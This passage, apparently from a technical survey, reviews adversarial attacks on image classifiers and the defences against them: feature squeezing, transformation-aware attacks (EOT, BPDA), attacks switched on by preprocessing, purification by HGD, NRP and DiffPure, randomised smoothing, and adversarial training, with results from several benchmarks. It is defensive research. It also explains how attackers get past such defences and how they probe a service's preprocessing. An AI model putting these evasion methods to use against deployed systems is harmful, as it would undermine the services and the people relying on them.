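A defender can also use a transformation to detect attacks. Weilin Xu, David Evans and Yanjun Qi proposed this in 2017 under the name feature squeezing. The service classifies the image as received and again after a transformation such as bit-depth reduction. It then measures the disagreement,

d(x) = ‖f(x) − f(t(x))‖₁

which adds up the differences between the two probabilities for each label, and rejects the image if d(x) exceeds a threshold.

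A classifier with three labels might return probabilities of 0.92, 0.05 and 0.03 for a clean image before the transformation and 0.86, 0.09 and 0.05 afterwards. The disagreement is 0.06 + 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.12. For an attacked image, the probabilities might change from 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05 to 0.70, 0.22 and 0.08, a disagreement of 1.26 out of a possible 2. With a threshold of 0.5, the defence would accept the clean image and reject the attacked one.

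Comparing the classifier's outputs before and after a transformation detects an attack only if the transformation disrupts it. When a perturbation survives compression, the classifier gives a confident wrong answer both times and the image passes the check. Comparison therefore tends to miss the same attacks that the transformation alone would fail to stop.

Some clean images also change their answer after a transformation, and these cause false alarms. Let p be the share of inputs that are attacks, D the share of attacks that the detector rejects, and F the share of clean inputs that it rejects. Then

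share of rejected inputs that are attacks = p · D / (p · D + (1 − p) · F)

Suppose a service receives a million images a day, 100 of them attacks, and the detector rejects 90% of attacks and 5% of clean images. It would reject 90 attacks and 49,995 clean images, so only about one rejection in 556 would be an attack. If 1% of the images were attacks, about one rejection in 6.5 would be an attack.

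Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. Even if the detector could reject only 0.1% of clean images and still catch 90 of the 100 attacks, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, or 11 for each attack stopped. Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after a rejection. Asking users to take another photograph is little trouble, but paying staff to check 50,000 images a day is expensive. Experiments that test equal numbers of clean and attacked images hide this problem, because with p = 0.5 about 95% of the images the detector rejects at the original threshold are attacks.

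### How attackers allow for a transformation

A random transformation makes a perturbation useless if it works on only one version of the image. The attacker can respond by raising the average loss over many versions. This method, expectation over transformation, draws N random transformations t₁ to t_N at each step and uses the gradient

(1/N) · Σ ∇ₓL(f(tᵢ(x)), y)

where f is the model used to craft the attack. This is the gradient averaging described earlier, applied to the defender's own transformation, and input diversity corresponds to N = 1. Guo, Rana and colleagues argued that randomness helps because the attacker has to fool the classifier on the whole range of possible images. In practice, a perturbation that works on most of them is enough.

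Some transformations, such as rounding, give the attacker no useful gradient. If pixels are rounded to eight evenly spaced values, 100 and 101 both become 109. A small change in the input has no effect on the output, so the calculated gradient is zero. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced in 2018, gets around this. The attacker applies the real transformation when computing the classifier's answer, but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For a transformation t whose output resembles its input, the simplest approximation is t(x) = x. The attacker then uses the gradient with respect to the transformed image as the gradient with respect to the original.

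The approximation can also follow the transformation more closely. The survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes training a neural network to imitate transformations so that gradients can pass through them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used BPDA, averaging and the target's weights to break two defences, one by Guo, Rana and colleagues and the other by Xie and colleagues.

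A transfer attacker can apply both techniques to a surrogate by putting their own copy of the transformation in front of it and attacking the combination, without contacting the target. The software for JPEG compression and resizing is public, and an attacker who doesn't know the exact settings can average over a range of them.

Against an attack built on a copy of the model, transforming the input helps only to the extent that it removes the perturbation. Guo, Rana and colleagues considered a defence stronger if it was difficult to differentiate, but that difficulty gives no protection here because the attacker never computes the target model's gradient.

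### Recent attacks through transformed inputs

Some newer attacks can get past input-level defences without being tailored to any particular one. The multi-scale attack of Guo, Wan and colleagues averages gradients over several resolutions. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and ε = 16/255, it succeeded on 25.3% of images against random resizing and padding. Combining it with BSR, an attack that shuffles and rotates blocks of the image before computing gradients, raised the success rate to 68.7%.

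The contest entry by Xie and colleagues ran on an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2, and Guo, Wan and colleagues also attacked a network of that kind without resizing and padding. If their tests of the defence used the same underlying network, comparing the two sets of success rates shows how much the transformation contributed:

| Surrogate and attack | Adversarially trained network | With random resizing and padding |
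|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, input diversity | 9.4% | 8.0% |
| Inception-v3, multi-scale | 27.2% | 25.3% |
| Inception-v3, multi-scale with BSR | 67.3% | 68.7% |
| Inception-v3 and Inception-v4, multi-scale with BSR | 83.5% | 84.9% |

On that reading, resizing and padding lowered the success rate of these attacks by at most two percentage points, and adversarial training provided nearly all the protection. All four attacks vary the image's size or layout while creating the perturbation, which probably helps them get past the defence.

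Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, crafted attacks that seek broad regions of high loss, again on Inception-v3 at ε = 16/255. The target misclassified 87.6% of the attacked images after JPEG compression, 89.8% after bit-depth reduction and 91.3% after random resizing and padding. The attack's success rates against six undefended standard networks ranged from 87.7% to 95.4%, so the transformations seem to have had little effect.

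The rate of 91.3% is much higher than the 25.3% in the multi-scale study, partly because the attack is stronger. The network behind the transformation probably matters too. Zhang and colleagues' method succeeded on only 50.9% of images against an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2, which suggests that they tested resizing and padding in front of a standard network. Their attack needs 800 gradient calculations per image, compared with ten for a basic momentum attack. A weaker method in the same comparison, GI-MI, succeeded on 48.8% to 57.6% of images against the three transformations and on 56.3% to 67.6% against the undefended networks. Transformations may therefore still reduce the success of less capable attackers.

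Preprocessing can be a larger obstacle when it selects a different part of the image. A face-recognition system finds the face, crops and resizes it, then compares it with stored photographs. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of preprocessing by using ArcFace as both surrogate and target and changing only the preprocessing. They tested attacks meant to stop the system from matching a photograph to the right person, using 3,000 photographs of 300 people and budgets of 8/255 or 12/255, depending on the attack.

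When attacker and target used the same face detector, at least 99% of the attacks succeeded. With different detectors, the success rate fell as low as 22%, for an attack called LowKey at 8/255. LowKey attacks crafted with Dlib, MediaPipe or Centerface succeeded only 47% to 58% of the time against systems using MTCNN, YOLO or RetinaFace. The last three detectors crop faces in similar ways, and attacks crafted with one succeeded at least 98% of the time against systems using another. The resizing method generally made little difference.

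Croft and colleagues then averaged the attack over nine versions of each image, five with crops from different detectors and four with different kinds of resizing. For attacks crafted with one detector (MTCNN) and tested on a system using another (OpenCV), LowKey's success rate rose from 66% to 90%, and a momentum attack's rose from 69% to 89%. These results overstate what an attacker could do against an unknown detector, because the target's detector came from the same software library as the five used for the crops. But they do show that an attacker doesn't need to know which common detector the target uses, as long as it is among those they prepare for.

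In most of these tests, the researchers kept the face crop from the original photograph. A real system would detect the face again in the attacked photograph. When the researchers did this with MTCNN, the perturbation shifted the crop slightly, which weakened two of the three attacks even though attacker and target used the same detector.

### Attacks that preprocessing switches on

An attacker can also use the transformation to complete the attack. *CAA* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds images that a classifier tends to label correctly before resizing and JPEG compression but incorrectly afterwards. Each image carries a smooth perturbation, which causes the error, and a fine-grained one, which counteracts it. Compression removes the fine-grained perturbation but leaves the smooth one.

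They trained a neural network to make the smooth perturbation, varying the image size and using JPEG qualities from 20 to 80. They replaced JPEG's rounding step with a smooth approximation so that gradients could pass through it. They then adjusted the fine-grained perturbation over 100 steps so that the surrogate would respond to the image much as it would to the clean original before preprocessing, and much as it would to the attacked image after preprocessing. The attacker doesn't need to know the target's exact settings.

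With ResNet-50 or DenseNet-201 as the surrogate and ε = 16/255, the average success rate after preprocessing reached 96.3% on models that the paper calls robust. Only four of these eight networks are described in the paper as adversarially trained. The others are Inception and ResNet models that other studies use as standard networks, so the average is weaker evidence about adversarial training than it seems. Almost all the models classified the original test images correctly, so ordinary errors explain little of the success rate. Before preprocessing, adversarially trained models labelled more than 84% of the camouflaged images correctly, and standard models more than 63%.

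The images also evaded an adversarial-example detector 89.2% of the time, about four times as often as those from competing attacks. Zou and colleagues cite feature squeezing as an example of the defences they want to evade, but they measured this rate on a different detector. Feature squeezing should be good at catching camouflaged images if it compares the image as received with a resized or compressed version, because resizing or compressing the image changes the model's answer. If the service resizes and compresses the image before running the check, both versions contain the active attack and the comparison may find nothing unusual.

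The same images can help an attacker find out what preprocessing a service uses. Zou and colleagues propose crafting a set for each candidate operation, submitting each set and counting how often the service's answer differs from its answer for the clean image. If the set designed for JPEG compression changes most of the answers, the service probably compresses its inputs. This takes some queries, but far less information than copying the model. If the service uses none of these operations, the attacker can apply the matching operation to a set locally and submit the results as an ordinary transfer attack.

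## Adding noise and cleaning the input with a learned model

JPEG compression and resizing treat every image the same way, whether or not it contains a perturbation. A defender can instead add random noise that masks the perturbation, or train a network to restore the clean image. Randomised smoothing uses noise, the denoisers HGD and NRP use a trained network, and DiffPure uses both. A benchmark published in February 2026 tested all four against transfer attacks. Several of them stopped a basic momentum attack almost completely, but the strongest attack defeated most of them.

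### Voting over noisy copies

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter developed randomised smoothing for ImageNet in 2019. The service makes many copies of the image and adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. It classifies each copy and returns the most common label. The classifier has to be trained on noisy images, since one trained only on clean images would misclassify many of the copies.

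Unlike the other defences in this section, smoothing comes with a guarantee. Let p be the probability that the classifier gives the winning label to a noisy copy. If p is above one half, no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below R can change the result of the vote:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a fraction p of the area under the curve to its left. The guarantee holds because a perturbation only shifts the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small, the old and new clouds overlap so much that the winning label must keep its majority. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.25, a label that wins 90% of the votes is safe up to R = 0.32, and one that wins 99% is safe up to 0.58.

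The service can only estimate p from a sample. Cohen and his colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image. Even if the model gives every copy the same label, the certified radius at 99.9% confidence is only about 0.95. A perturbation that changes all 150,528 values of a standard image by 16/255 has an ℓ2 norm of 24.3, about 25 times as large. A perturbation with a norm of 0.95, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by about 0.6/255, less than one brightness level. Smoothing may still help against changes of 16/255, but the guarantee doesn't cover them.

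More noise gives a larger radius but makes the picture harder to recognise. Cohen and his colleagues' ImageNet classifiers labelled 67% of clean images correctly at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.

### Training a network to remove the perturbation

A denoiser D takes the attacked image, estimates the perturbation and subtracts it. The simplest way to train one is to compare its output with the clean image pixel by pixel. However, small leftover errors can grow as they pass through the classifier's layers. Zhang and colleagues describe the high-level representation guided denoiser, HGD, as a response to this error amplification. Fangzhou Liao and colleagues, who introduced it in 2018, trained the denoiser on the classifier's response:

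minimise over D: ‖f(D(x_adv)) − f(x)‖₁

Here f returns the classifier's values at or near its last layer, x is the clean image and x_adv is the attacked image. During training, the classifier's weights stay fixed and the gradient passes through the classifier to the denoiser. The denoiser therefore learns to remove whatever would change the classification, even if some harmless noise remains. HGD won the NIPS 2017 defence contest, in which random resizing and padding came second.

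HGD learns from examples of particular attacks on particular classifiers. In 2020, Muzammal Naseer and colleagues tried to avoid this dependence with the neural representation purifier (NRP). Their method creates training perturbations without labels, by pushing an image's features in a fixed network as far as possible from those of the clean image. The purifier learns to remove these perturbations by producing images that match the clean image's features and pixels and that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. A defender can put the trained purifier in front of any image classifier without retraining either network.

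### Purification by diffusion

A diffusion model generates images by starting from noise and removing a little at a time. Weili Nie and colleagues used one as a defence in 2022, calling the method DiffPure. It first adds noise to the attacked image:

x_t = √α · x_adv + √(1 − α) · z

Here z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the time t rises from 0 to 1. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step until t is back to 0, and an ordinary classifier labels the result.

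If t is too low, the added noise leaves much of the perturbation visible, and the model restores it along with the picture. Nie and colleagues proved that noised attacked images and noised clean images become statistically more alike as t rises. But the cleaned image can also drift further from the original, because the model has to invent the details that the noise has hidden. With too much noise, the result may look natural but show a different breed of dog.

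For ImageNet they chose t = 0.15 and tested it at a budget of 4/255. With the standard noise schedule, this makes α about 0.79. Relative to the image, the noise has a standard deviation of about 66/255, four times the largest change that a budget of 16/255 allows.

That much noise hides the perturbation at any single pixel, but an attack changes all the pixels in a coordinated pattern. At the full budget, the pattern has an ℓ2 norm of 24.3, more than 90 times the noise's standard deviation of 0.26 along that direction. Whether the pattern survives depends on the diffusion model, which may remove a pattern that looks like noise but keep one that resembles part of a picture. The pattern is about as large relative to the noise in randomised smoothing at σ = 0.25, where the classifier has to ignore it without a model to clean the image.

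HGD and NRP each run one extra network once per image. Smoothing runs the classifier once for every noisy copy. A standard diffusion model divides its process into 1,000 steps, so DiffPure at t = 0.15 needs about 150 passes through a large network before classification begins. The service does this extra computation for every image, including the great majority that nobody has attacked.

In *Efficient Preemptive Robustification with Image Sharpening*, Liang and Pun (2026) argue that defences applied after an attack add substantial cost for limited benefit. They instead sharpen the clean image before any attack, which takes a single convolution. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 10/255, mild sharpening raised the average accuracy of 17 other models under the MA attack from 41.3% to 56.0%. This could help if someone tampers with an image in transit, but not if the attacker supplies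 the image.

### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues tested the four defences and an adversarially trained model on 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images, resized to 224 by 224 pixels. They usually crafted the attacks on a ResNet-50 with ε = 16/255, using ten steps for untargeted attacks. They compared more than a hundred attack methods that change the gradient update, the input, the loss or the surrogate, combine several surrogates, or train a network to generate perturbations. They counted any wrong answer as a successful attack.

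The two attacks in the table are MI-FGSM, the basic momentum attack, and OPS, which had the highest average success rate among the untargeted attacks.

| Defence | MI-FGSM | OPS |
|---|---|---|
| HGD | 17.9% | 98.1% |
| Randomised smoothing | 27.4% | 69.4% |
| NRP | 58.5% | 92.5% |
| DiffPure | 13.3% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | 40.6% | 60.9% |

OPS succeeded on 90.6% to 98.8% of images against the seven undefended models other than the surrogate. HGD and NRP therefore gave almost no protection against it, and DiffPure did only slightly better than an undefended vision transformer. Smoothing and adversarial training retained more accuracy under OPS, although MI-FGSM succeeded more often against them than against DiffPure.

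That apparent weakness is largely due to the scoring rule, which also counts clean errors. Wang and colleagues do not name the classifier behind each defence or give its clean error. Their weakest attacks, however, suggest an upper limit. If no attack corrects more mistakes than it causes, a defended model's clean error can't exceed its lowest failure rate under any untargeted attack in the benchmark. Subtracting that limit gives a minimum estimate of how many initially correct images each attack turned wrong:

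| Defence | Upper limit on clean error | Correct images turned wrong by MI-FGSM | By OPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| HGD | 1.4% | at least 17% | at least 98% |
| Randomised smoothing | 26.2% | at least 2% | at least 59% |
| NRP | 15.3% | at least 51% | at least 91% |
| DiffPure | 8.4% | at least 5% | at least 88% |
| Adversarial training | 38.4% | at least 4% | at least 37% |

The true clean errors may be lower than these limits, in which case the attacks did more damage than estimated. If the limits are close to the true values, smoothing and adversarial training blocked nearly all of MI-FGSM's effect, and adversarial training kept the most correct answers under OPS. Both defences also made many mistakes on clean images. A service that switched from an accurate undefended model to either of them would face those mistakes even when nobody attacked it.

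Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced OPS in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space* and ran their image tests on the same public benchmark software. They list a ResNet-50 as the classifier behind smoothing and a ResNet-101 as the classifier behind both HGD and NRP. The 2026 benchmark may have used the same models, although one of its results casts doubt on this for NRP. When the attacker added VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 to the ResNet-50 surrogate, the success rate rose from 58.5% to 93.8% against NRP, but only from 13.3% to 20.6% against DiffPure. One explanation is that NRP was protecting one of the three added networks. The attacker would then have had the classifier's own weights, and the 93.8% would not be a true transfer result.

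### Which perturbations survive cleaning

How well an attack transfers to undefended models doesn't reliably predict how well it works after cleaning. MI-FGSM and the translation-invariant attack, which blurs each gradient before taking a step, both succeeded on 57.9% of images against an undefended VGG-16. Against DiffPure, the translation-invariant attack succeeded on 32.3%, compared with 13.3% for MI-FGSM. It also did better against smoothing (32.5% compared with 27.4%) and HGD (25.4% compared with 17.9%). Smoother perturbations seem harder to remove, perhaps because they look more like gradual changes in colour or shading.

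HGD's results varied even more between attacks that train a network to generate perturbations. ADA fooled an undefended Inception-v3 on 75.9% of images but succeeded on only 1.4% against HGD. GE-ADVGAN succeeded on 79.8% against the undefended model and still reached 73.5% against HGD. A defender who tested HGD only on ADA would therefore greatly overestimate its protection against other attacks of this kind.

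Changing the surrogate can also strengthen an attack. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of real images more closely. DRA succeeded on 85.7% of images against smoothing and 70.8% against adversarial training, both higher than OPS, but it did worse than OPS against HGD, NRP and DiffPure. The strongest attack therefore depends on the defence, and an attacker who knows the defence can choose accordingly.

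Most targeted attacks failed against these defences. Excluding OPS, no targeted attack in the benchmark had a success rate above 0.4% against smoothing, 0.3% against adversarial training or 2.9% against DiffPure. The best reached 18.1% against NRP and 86.8% against HGD. The reported targeted rates for OPS are far higher, including 45.2% against adversarial training, although it reached only 13.0% to 34.3% against undefended models other than the surrogate. A defended model should not be easier to steer towards a chosen label than an undefended one, so the OPS rates against defences would make more sense if the evaluation had counted any wrong label as a success.

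### How OPS works and what it costs

OPS stands for operator-perturbation-based stochastic optimisation. Guo, Liu and colleagues assume that the unknown target behaves like a slightly altered version of the surrogate. They can't sample such models directly, so they imitate them by altering the surrogate's input in two ways.

At each step, the attack calculates the ordinary gradient for the current image. It then adds random noise of several sizes, with limits from half to three times the perturbation budget. It applies chains of one to four randomly chosen operations, such as rescaling or random resizing and padding, to each noisy image. It averages all the gradients and uses the result in a normal momentum step. The noise affects only the gradient calculation, and the final image stays within the budget.

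With N_e noise samples and N_p operations for each, an attack of T steps needs

T · (N_e · N_p + 1)

gradient calculations. The default of five noise samples and five operations over ten steps requires 260, compared with ten for MI-FGSM. The researchers also tested larger settings, crafting their attacks on a ResNet-18 with ε = 16/255:

| Noise samples × operations | Gradient calculations | Smoothing | HGD | NRP |
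|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 260 | 42.7% | 90.6% | 69.7% |
| 10 × 10 | 1,010 | 50.9% | 95.9% | 81.9% |
| 30 × 30 | 9,010 | 57.8% | 97.8% | 86.4% |

The default setting achieves most of the gain against HGD, while success against smoothing and NRP keeps rising with more computation. Even 9,010 gradient calculations per image are feasible for someone attacking a few chosen images, and they can all be done without querying the target.

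OPS probably does well against smoothing and DiffPure partly because it adds random noise to images while crafting the perturbation. At a budget of 16/255, this noise can reach 48/255, which favours perturbations that still work on noisy images. Its resizing operations similarly favour perturbations that still work after changes in scale. This resembles expectation over transformation, except that OPS uses a general collection of changes and needs no knowledge of the defence.

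Part of the advantage may come from more computation. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, argue that attacks of this type should be compared using the same number of transformed images. They gave every attack 21 per step, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and ε = 16/255. Their method, FRO, stretches and shrinks parts of the image and then tilts it in perspective. It had the highest success rate in eight of nine defended settings, ahead of OPS and four other attacks. The defences included smoothing, HGD, NRP and DiffPure. OPS is therefore probably not the strongest transfer attack possible against these defences.

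### Replication and smaller budgets

In *The Power of Decaying Steps*, a second group (Tao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) obtained similar results with OPS against some of the defences. They also used a ResNet-50 surrogate, 1,000 images from the NIPS 2017 dataset and ε = 16/255. OPS succeeded on 97.2% of images against HGD, 65.3% against smoothing and 58.3% against adversarial training, which is one to four percentage points below the rates in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. Some figures for older attacks on undefended models are identical in the two papers and may have been copied, but the OPS figures all differ and probably come from a new run.

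The results agreed less closely for MEF, a gradient-based attack that seeks flat regions of the loss. It succeeded on 74.5% of images against HGD in this study and 86.7% in the benchmark, although both used the same surrogate architecture and budget. Given differences of this size, small gaps between attacks in either table are weak evidence that one attack is stronger than another. Tao and colleagues did not report results for NRP or DiffPure, so their study doesn't confirm the high success rates of OPS against those two defences.

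The results above also don't show how OPS would perform against these defences at smaller budgets. Tao and colleagues varied the budget, but only against an undefended Inception-v3, where success rose with the budget. All four groups whose defence results for OPS appear above used 16/255. This matters most for DiffPure, whose designers tested their ImageNet setting at 4/255. Shrinking every pixel change to a quarter would reduce the perturbation's ℓ2 norm from 24.3 to about 6.1, while DiffPure's noise would stay the same. DiffPure could therefore do much better at 4/255 than its 88.9% failure rate at 16/255 suggests, but the 16/255 result alone isn't enough to work out how much better.

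### Attacks that use the purifier itself

Anish Athalye and Nicholas Carlini had already shown in 2018 that learned cleaning fails against an attacker with full access. They treated HGD's denoiser and classifier as one network, calculated gradients through both, and reduced HGD's accuracy to 0% with a smaller budget than the benchmark's. Their attack requires the weights of both the denoiser and the classifier. OPS used neither set of weights and still reduced HGD's accuracy to 1.9%.

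DiffPure is harder to attack in this way because the attacker has to calculate gradients through a long series of steps, and the random noise changes the result each time. Nie and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of about 71% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using a standard set of strong attacks and an approximate method for calculating the gradients. In 2023, Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim attacked the same defence with gradients from a shortened version of the cleaning process, averaged over many random runs. Robust accuracy was only about 47% under their attack, because the earlier attacks had been less effective at finding the defence's failures.

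The 47% accuracy against an attacker with full access cannot be compared directly with the 11.1% that DiffPure retained against OPS in the benchmark, because the two figures come from different datasets and budgets. An attacker with the weights of both the purifier and the classifier could still submit the same OPS images, so DiffPure's accuracy against the best possible attack under the benchmark's conditions is at most 11.1%.

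Keeping the purifier secret prevents an attacker from computing exact gradients through it. This protects against the methods of Athalye and Carlini and of Lee and Kim, which depend on those gradients, but not against OPS, which never uses the purifier. As with JPEG compression, an attacker can also prepare for DiffPure specifically by putting a public diffusion model in front of the surrogate. None of the attacks in the benchmark needed this step.

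## Adversarial training against attacks from ordinary surrogates

Unlike defences that clean or transform the input, adversarial training changes the classifier's weights so that small perturbations do less damage. It adds no extra work per image once the model is in service. When attackers use surrogates that had only standard training, it stops nearly all transfer attacks at small perturbation budgets and most of them at 16/255. However, the model makes more mistakes on clean images and takes several times as long to train.

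### Training on the worst perturbation

In 2017, Aleksander Madry and colleagues proposed choosing the weights θ that minimise the average loss on the worst permitted version of each training image:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ, with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε, of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here f is the network with weights θ. The inner maximum is a white-box attack on that network, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the images the attack produces. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so PGD approximates it.

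A training step begins with a batch of perhaps 128 images and their correct labels. With the weights held fixed, PGD takes K steps on each image to raise its loss. The training program then calculates the gradient of the loss on the attacked images with respect to the weights, and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. PGD attacks the next batch using the updated weights. With K = 7, each training step needs eight gradient calculations instead of one.

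For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact answer. Write the two labels as y = +1 and y = −1, and let the classifier predict the sign of w · x, where w holds its weights. The attacker's best move lowers the margin to

y · (w · x) − ε · Σ|wᵢ|

In the earlier four-input example, the absolute values of the weights sum to 6 and ε is 0.1, which gives the loss of 0.6. Suppose one input is weakly useful, so that y · xᵢ averages 0.05. A weight of 1 on that input adds 0.05 to the average margin on clean data but lets the attacker subtract 0.1. Standard training will use the input, while adversarial training tends to push its weight to zero. Thousands of such inputs together can raise clean accuracy considerably, and the adversarially trained classifier loses that gain.

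A standard surrogate relies on what Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features, so much of the perturbation crafted on it changes features that the robust target does not rely on.

### What the training covers

If a model labels an image correctly under every perturbation within the budget, it doesn't matter which model an attacker used to craft the perturbation. A target's failure rate under a transfer attack therefore cannot exceed its failure rate under the best possible white-box attack with the same budget. In practice, adversarial training doesn't fully protect a model, because PGD can miss the worst perturbation and robustness on the training images only partly carries over to new ones.

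The argument also covers only the size and type of change used in training. If a model is trained against changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value, a perturbation within this limit on a standard 224 by 224 image has an ℓ2 norm of at most 6.1. Turning a single value from black to white has an ℓ2 norm of only 1, but the change is almost 64 times the per-value limit. The argument doesn't directly cover such a change, or a rotated photograph or a printed sticker. Some protection may carry over, but the defender has to test for it.

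TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, adds a stability penalty to the ordinary loss on the clean image. The penalty measures how far the network's probabilities can move within the perturbation budget, and the defender can increase the penalty's weight to trade clean accuracy for robustness.

### Thirteen attacks on ImageNet

Many transfer attacks are known for their results on undefended models. *TransferBench*, a framework for testing attacks that combine several surrogates, criticises earlier evaluations for leaving out robust targets. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested 13 attacks on two ResNet-50 models, one standard and one adversarially trained. It used 5,000 ImageNet images and a main budget of 4/255, the same as RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models.

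Nine of the attacks relied only on transfer from a standard WideResNet-50-2. They included momentum, input diversity, the translation-invariant attack and Gubri's LGV. Two others, BASES and TREMBA, combined standard surrogates with queries to the target. BASES uses the target's outputs to adjust the weight given to each of ten surrogates. TREMBA trains a network to generate perturbations, then uses queries to search among those the network can produce. The last two, Square and SignFlip, used no surrogate and up to 1,000 queries per image.

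Djilani and colleagues count a success when the attack changes the target's answer, so the target's existing mistakes don't inflate the rates:

| Attack | Standard model, 4/255 | Robust model, 4/255 | Standard model, 16/255 | Robust model, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 57.8% | 1.5% | 88.8% | 10.5% |
| Input diversity | 71.3% | 1.9% | 94.6% | 12.1% |
| Translation-invariant | 43.6% | 2.3% | 83.5% | 15.6% |
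| LGV | 90.1% | 1.3% | 99.7% | 15.2% |
| BASES | 81.1% | 2.8% | 99.6% | 13.8% |
| TREMBA | 89.6% | 3.6% | 99.8% | 32.7% |

The paper also gives LGV's rate against the robust model at 4/255 as 2.9%, without explaining why the two figures differ. By either figure, LGV almost never works on the robust model, though it is one of the strongest attacks on the standard one. MI-FGSM's rate of 10.5% at 16/255 is consistent with the earlier estimate that clean errors made up most of its 40.6% rate in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues.

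The protection weakens as the perturbation budget grows, but it doesn't disappear. MI-FGSM's success rate rises from 1.5% to 3.5% when the budget doubles to 8/255, and to 10.5% when it doubles again. More computation helps the attacker much less. With five times as many steps at 16/255, MI-FGSM reaches 12.7% and LGV 16.4%. Doubling the queries raises the success rate of BASES from 13.8% to 14.1% and that of TREMBA from 32.7% to 37.8%. Djilani and colleagues call the effect of extra queries negligible, which is fair for BASES but less so for TREMBA.

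At the small budget, Square succeeded on 16% of images against the robust model, much better than any transfer attack, so an operator who adopts adversarial training still has reason to limit queries. Its success rate at 16/255 is unclear because the paper gives a figure of 79% twice, once apparently for the standard model and once for the larger budget with twice as many queries.

### Stronger defences and one weak ensemble

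The second experiment covered nine defended models from RobustBench, although the paper's abstract counts eight. It added a fourteenth attack, SGM, which favours gradients that pass through a network's shortcut connections. It also compared the results with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks that has access to the target's weights. Five of the models show the pattern at 4/255:

| Robust target | AutoAttack | MI-FGSM | LGV | TREMBA | Square |
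|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 4.1% | 20.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.8% | 1.7% | 2.9% | 3.6% | 16.1% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.9% | 1.3% | 2.6% | 3.2% | 15.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 26.0% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 1.5% | 8.6% |
| Swin-L | 26.0% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 8.7% |

The first three models had plain adversarial training. The last two are much larger and also had extensive pre-training, heavy data augmentation and weight averaging. These additions lowered the success rate of every attack in the table. Size alone did little against transfer attacks. Going from ResNet-18 to WideResNet-50-2 cut AutoAttack's success rate by almost eight percentage points but barely changed the rates of the transfer attacks, MI-FGSM and LGV.

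For the robust ResNet-50, the best pure transfer attack in the experiment finds a successful perturbation for about 3% of images, while AutoAttack finds one for 44%. Many harmful perturbations exist within the budget, but attacks built on standard surrogates rarely find them. Keeping the weights secret therefore protects this model much more than it protects a purifier that OPS already defeats. This advantage lasts only while attackers use ordinary surrogates, and robust ones are also available for download.

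An ensemble that combines a robust Swin-L with a standard ConvNeXtV2 was an exception to this pattern. It had the lowest failure rate under AutoAttack, at 25.5%, but MI-FGSM succeeded against it on 2.0% of images, compared with 0.6% for the robust Swin-L, and BASES succeeded on 4.8%, compared with 1.3%. Djilani and colleagues suggest that this happens because the ensemble's standard half resembles the attackers' surrogates. The rates are small, but a defender who chose between the two models by AutoAttack score alone would pick the one that does worse against transfer attacks.

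### Resisting transfer by changing the learning rate

A target can also resist transfer by differing from the surrogate. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2026) tried to create this difference through ordinary training settings, mainly the learning rate, which scales each weight update. Their method needs no attacked images.

A low learning rate lets the network settle in sharper minima of the training loss. Near a minimum where the loss has curvature c, a step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηc, so the distance shrinks only if c is below 2/η. At η = 0.1, training can settle only where the curvature is below 20, whereas at η = 0.001 the limit is 2,000.

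When a model's loss is sharp with respect to its weights, it tends to be sharp with respect to the input too. The input gradient then changes more abruptly as the input changes, and is less likely to match the gradient of a surrogate trained in the usual way. The extended version of *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) reports that the median cosine similarity between the target's and surrogate's gradients was about 0.25 at high learning rates and approached 0 as the target's learning rate fell.

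Zimmer and Karame support this with an upper bound on the chance that an attack transfers. The target's part of the bound is

ξ / ( m − ε · B · (1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − σ · ε² )

where ξ is the target's average loss on clean data, m the smallest loss it would have on a wrong label, B the greatest length of its input gradient, S the greatest cosine similarity between the two models' gradients, and σ the target's greatest curvature with respect to the input. Reducing S lowers the bound. But raising σ, which is what a low learning rate does, makes the denominator smaller and the bound higher. Their conclusion therefore needs the fall in similarity to outweigh the rise in curvature, which the formula doesn't guarantee. If S fell from 0.25 to 0, the expression in brackets would fall only from 1.79 to 1.71. The case for the method rests on the experiments.

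Those experiments mostly used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The transfer attack looked for flat regions of high loss across ten surrogates with different architectures and default training settings. The query attack was Square, limited to 500 queries. The paper's formula defines robust accuracy as the share of images whose label the attack leaves unchanged.

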